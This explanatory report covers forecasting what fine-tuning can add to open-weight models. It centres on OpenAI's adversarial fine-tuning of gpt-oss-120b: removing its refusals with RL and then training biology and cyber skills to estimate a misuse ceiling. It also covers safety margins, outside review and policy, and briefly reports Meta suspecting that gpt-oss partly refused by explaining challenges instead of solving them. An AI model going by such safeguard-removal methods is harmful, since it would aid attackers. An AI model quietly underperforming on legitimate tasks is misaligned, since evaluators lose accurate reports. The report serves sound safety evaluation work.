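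Pretraining itself can lower what fine-tuning achieves, through overtraining or through the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues saw in very small models. The loss from overtraining was only a few per cent, and much of it came from forgetting general skills. When OLMo-1B was fine-tuned to work with images, its score on image tasks kept improving with more pretraining, while some of its other abilities got worse. Someone who wants one narrow skill from a released model may not care about those losses, so a developer can't rely on overtraining to limit misuse. For a forecast, the main lesson is that a rising base score doesn't guarantee a rising fine-tuned score.

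### How far ahead and how precisely

The most precise forecasts are for models that somebody has already fine-tuned many times. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts the final result of a fine-tuning run from its first 100 steps and from dataset features such as size and repetitiveness. On 370 held-out runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the typical error was about 1.5 percentage points on MMLU, and 95.1% of predictions were within 3 points. That would be precise enough for most decisions about release. But the predictor was trained on hundreds of completed runs of the same model, all using LoRA adapters. The developer of a new base model has no such collection, and making one would take far more compute than the single trial run the predictor was meant to replace.

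Without that history, the developer can predict much less. Base scores are good at separating models several points apart but nearly useless for models within a point of each other. The best demonstrated forecast of an ability that hasn't appeared yet reaches about four times the compute of the models used to make it, and only on some tasks. Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's forecasts for abilities that had already begun to improve, which reached a thousand times the compute. Those forecasts were about larger pretraining runs, though, not what outsiders might do to a finished model.

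A developer with one unreleased model would therefore do best to fine-tune it on the ability in question, measure the score at several points, and treat any extrapolation beyond the longest run as a rough estimate. How much safety margin to add is a separate decision. The estimate is also only valid if later users have similar data and methods. Qwen2.5-32B did far better after distillation from R1 than after DeepSeek's RL, and a learning curve fitted to the RL run would not have predicted the difference.

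## gpt-oss: testing the ceiling before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can fine-tune the model as hard as it can to estimate how far outsiders could take it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with 117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. OpenAI pointed out that refusal rates are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker can train the model to stop refusing and then train it in the dangerous skill itself. Its researchers therefore fine-tuned the model as an attacker would, which they called malicious fine-tuning, to find the "ceiling for adversarial misuse".

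### The simulated attacker

OpenAI imagined an attacker who knows machine learning, has good RL software, can collect specialised data and can spend seven figures in dollars on computing, but can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. It tested biology and cybersecurity. It left out the third risk it tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because it thought gpt-oss was far from dangerous there and that more fine-tuning would change little.

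The team first used RL to bring the model's refusals close to zero, which didn't harm its general abilities. It then ran more RL on biology tasks, with a web browser, and on cybersecurity tasks, with a browser and a terminal. Gpt-oss had already been through a lot of RL, so OpenAI expected targeted gains and no dramatic change. The experiment therefore measures what fine-tuning can add to a finished model, which is probably less than it could add to the base model.

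OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below High in both areas. For biology, it also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

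### Biology and cybersecurity scores

The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. The one-point lead means little because it came from a near-final version of the weights, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the released version, shows o3 ahead on that test too. When asked to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, every model scored below 42%, the median score for scientists with PhDs.

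The largest gain was on written questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to ending refusals and to browser access, so the fine-tuning mainly brought out what the model could already do. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model did on average about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

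In cybersecurity, fine-tuning barely helped. The main test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden string. On challenges meant for professionals, the fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was small enough to be due to chance. In simulated networks that required a complete attack, no model succeeded without help. Many attempts failed for reasons that had little to do with security, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches. Training the model on successful attempts by a predecessor of o3 made no difference, and no other method added more than 4 points.

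An attacker can also let the model try again and again. To estimate how many attempts this would take, OpenAI fitted a formula for pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A smaller α describes a model that tends to fail the same way each time, so retrying helps less. If p were 20%, reaching 75% would take 7 attempts with α at 1 and 39 with α at 0.5. For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, the fitted formula gave 367 attempts. OpenAI thought this might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws in private, but would likely deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system.

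The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally better at biology than the other open models, but on most tests at least one of them came close. The team had not fine-tuned those models or given them the same tools, so it probably underestimated what they could do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area even after fine-tuning, and the company published the weights in August 2025.

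### The outside reviewers and the missing threshold

SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. For instance, it added training data on debugging laboratory procedures and a new test built from unpublished procedures.

METR (2025) made seventeen of the recommendations and marked six as urgent. METR believes OpenAI carried out five of those six. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not disclose the thresholds or the reasons for them.

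Without knowing the threshold, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how far below it gpt-oss was. The gap may have been small. METR describes o3 as close to High because it had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's tests.

The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only proposals that it could carry out in 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. METR also didn't consider developers with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker, such as, in METR's example, a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the result. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It made one material edit at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions stayed the same.

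### From a lower bound to an upper bound

The score a team reaches by fine-tuning a model is only a lower bound on what fine-tuning can achieve, because another team might do better with a larger budget or at a later date. OpenAI makes the same point about its capture-the-flag results, which it calls likely "lower bounds" because better software around the model or better elicitation could raise them substantially. But deciding whether to release a model requires an upper bound. OpenAI's result provides one only if later users don't have more money, better data, stronger teacher models or better methods than OpenAI had in mid-2025.

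The assumption of a limited budget is plausible for a lone attacker, but much less so for everyone who will ever train the model. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at two dollars an hour. An attacker with a seven-figure budget might therefore be able to pay for as much computing as the original run, and would mostly lack the expertise and data to use it well. Spending also accumulates, because one group can publish its fine-tuned weights and the next can continue training from them.

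OpenAI had better data than most outsiders in some respects, but worse data than specialists in others. It had private biology datasets that a novice could not have put together, but it describes its training sets as small and incomplete. The cybersecurity set held 264 challenges and no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI also did not try restoring the hazardous documents it had filtered out of pretraining, which it lists as a possible source of further gains. One comparison suggests that more ordinary biology text would add little. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, and the two did about equally well on biology tests.

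OpenAI had better teacher models than the public because it could generate training data with o3 and its predecessor. That advantage disappears as open models improve. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced an open model with 816 billion parameters, seven times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Anyone with enough hardware can now use it as a teacher.

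Better methods are the hardest to allow for, because nobody can test them before they are invented. OpenAI used the same RL software as for its own reasoning models. Few outsiders could match that software in 2025, but such tools spread. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes public software for both SFT and RL, released with Meta's model. gpt-oss failed at cybersecurity largely because of general weaknesses as an agent, so a better method for training agents could raise its cybersecurity scores even if the people using that method had no interest in hacking.

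A developer can therefore put a bound on what later fine-tuning will add only in fairly narrow circumstances. The clearest case is a skill that depends on information few people have, that no available model can teach, and that stops improving when the developer repeats its own fine-tuning with increasingly large budgets. Even then, the bound holds only while those conditions last. General programming meets none of them, because good data and capable teacher models are easy to get.

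Others could check OpenAI's forecast by running its tests on versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned since its release. Some of the biology tests are private, but many of the capture-the-flag challenges are public. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives later scores for gpt-oss-120b, but only for the unmodified model, which solved 11 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public set. Meta noticed that the model sometimes explained how to solve a challenge instead of solving it, and suspected a mild form of refusal. OpenAI had found no refusals in its own cybersecurity tests. If Meta is right, the unmodified model's cybersecurity scores may understate its ability.

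### How long a margin lasts

A developer can allow for growth by releasing a model only if its fine-tuned score is well below the danger level. The following numbers are invented to show how long such a margin might last. Suppose that the danger level on some test is 60 and that the developer's fine-tuned model scores 48, which leaves 12 points. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in training adds 8 points, in line with the logarithmic learning curves that Cai and colleagues fitted. The best-funded outsider starts with the same budget as the developer, and that budget grows by a factor of r each year. The margin then lasts

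12 / (8 × log₁₀ r) years.

The margin runs out when someone spends about 32 times what the developer spent on its test. That takes 1.5 years if budgets grow tenfold a year, or about 3.1 years if they grow threefold.

This calculation assumes that more spending is the only thing that changes. The next table shows what happens to the same margin if something else changes immediately after release.

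| Change after release | Margin lasts, tenfold growth (years) | Margin lasts, threefold growth (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| A new method makes training ten times as efficient | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A new method raises the gain from 8 to 12 points per tenfold increase | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| A new teacher adds 10 points | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| A new teacher adds 25 points | 0 | 0 |

The last row is realistic, since distilling DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen2.5-32B beat RL on the same model by about that much in competition mathematics. Training with a new teacher follows a different learning curve, and we can't infer its starting point or slope from the old curve.

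The developer could choose a wider margin. It would need 19 points to cover five years of threefold growth and another 25 to cover a new teacher, for a total of 44. It could then release only models that score 16 or less after its own fine-tuning, which might rule out most models that anyone would want to use.

OpenAI's results aren't enough for the same calculation on gpt-oss, because it would require the unpublished threshold and scores from fine-tuning runs with several budgets.

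### What the rules ask and what later releases did

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers who sign it must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before they continue development or deployment, using risk tiers "with built-in safety margins". Many of the overview's safeguards, such as continuous monitoring and phased access, assume that the developer still controls the model, so developers who publish a model's weights have to rely more on the safety margin.

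The Code also requires developers to set measurable criteria for acceptable risk in advance and to have independent evaluators test their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip the outside tests if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similarity depends on benchmark scores and on features such as architecture. These are weak evidence of how much a model will gain from fine-tuning, since Cai and colleagues found that models with similar base scores can differ widely after the same fine-tuning.

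The Commission's one-third rule helps determine who is responsible for a heavily modified version of a model, but the original developer can't use it to predict what that version will be able to do.

OpenAI holds that a developer assessing an open release should test "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological risks, also recommends adversarially fine-tuning models and testing them before release.

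Not every developer runs malicious fine-tuning tests. Meta left them out of its May 2026 report on Code World Model, an open programming model with 32 billion parameters, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It said that it intended to explore such tests in future. The assumption is a poor one for published weights, because a non-expert can download a version that an expert has already modified. Meta instead compared the model with gpt-oss-120b and two other open models, and found it no more dangerous than they were.

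In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its closed model Muse Spark. The model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, contains no results from malicious fine-tuning. Meta tested Glimmer's knowledge of biology and chemistry, but inferred its cybersecurity rating from that of Muse Spark, a stronger model rated moderate or lower. That inference is reasonable for Glimmer as released, but it doesn't cover a version that someone else has trained further unless Meta also has evidence of how much such training could add.

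Meta has another kind of margin because it holds back its best models. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Alexandr Wang of Meta said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Holding back a generation gives a company time to see what people do with its strongest model before it publishes a weaker one. But the company can't learn from a closed model what outsiders would do with the weights.

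### The case for and against release

OpenAI's evidence gave good grounds for expecting little immediate harm. A team with excellent tools, private data and strong teachers had tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, and its best version was roughly as capable as a model that OpenAI already considered below High. Few outsiders could have done much better within a few months. Comparable open models were also available, so an attacker who could not get gpt-oss would have lost little. In the ICLR 2026 version of the study, OpenAI concludes that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss is limited. In return for that small risk, people got a model that came close to o3 on health questions and that they could adapt and run privately on a single graphics chip.

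The comparison with other open models will also stay useful for longer than the comparison with High. Suppose a stronger open model appears in 2027 and someone uses it to teach gpt-oss a dangerous skill. The student is unlikely to go far beyond its teacher, which the attacker could have used directly, so the release of gpt-oss would matter mainly to people who need a smaller model. This argument is weaker if the teacher is a closed model with safeguards, because an attacker might collect many harmless-looking answers from it and use them to train a student that has no safeguards.

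The case against release rests on the total danger from open models. If each developer shows only that its model is slightly better than the last one, a series of acceptable releases can add up to a level of danger that nobody would have accepted in one step. OpenAI acknowledges this and argues that developers should also consider absolute risk. It expects that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

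The evidence about absolute risk was weak because the threshold was secret, the fine-tuned model was close to o3 in biology, and o3 was close to the threshold. OpenAI could reasonably say that gpt-oss was not highly dangerous in August 2025 and was unlikely to become so within months. It had no comparable evidence for 2027 or 2028, when people will still be able to download and train the same weights.
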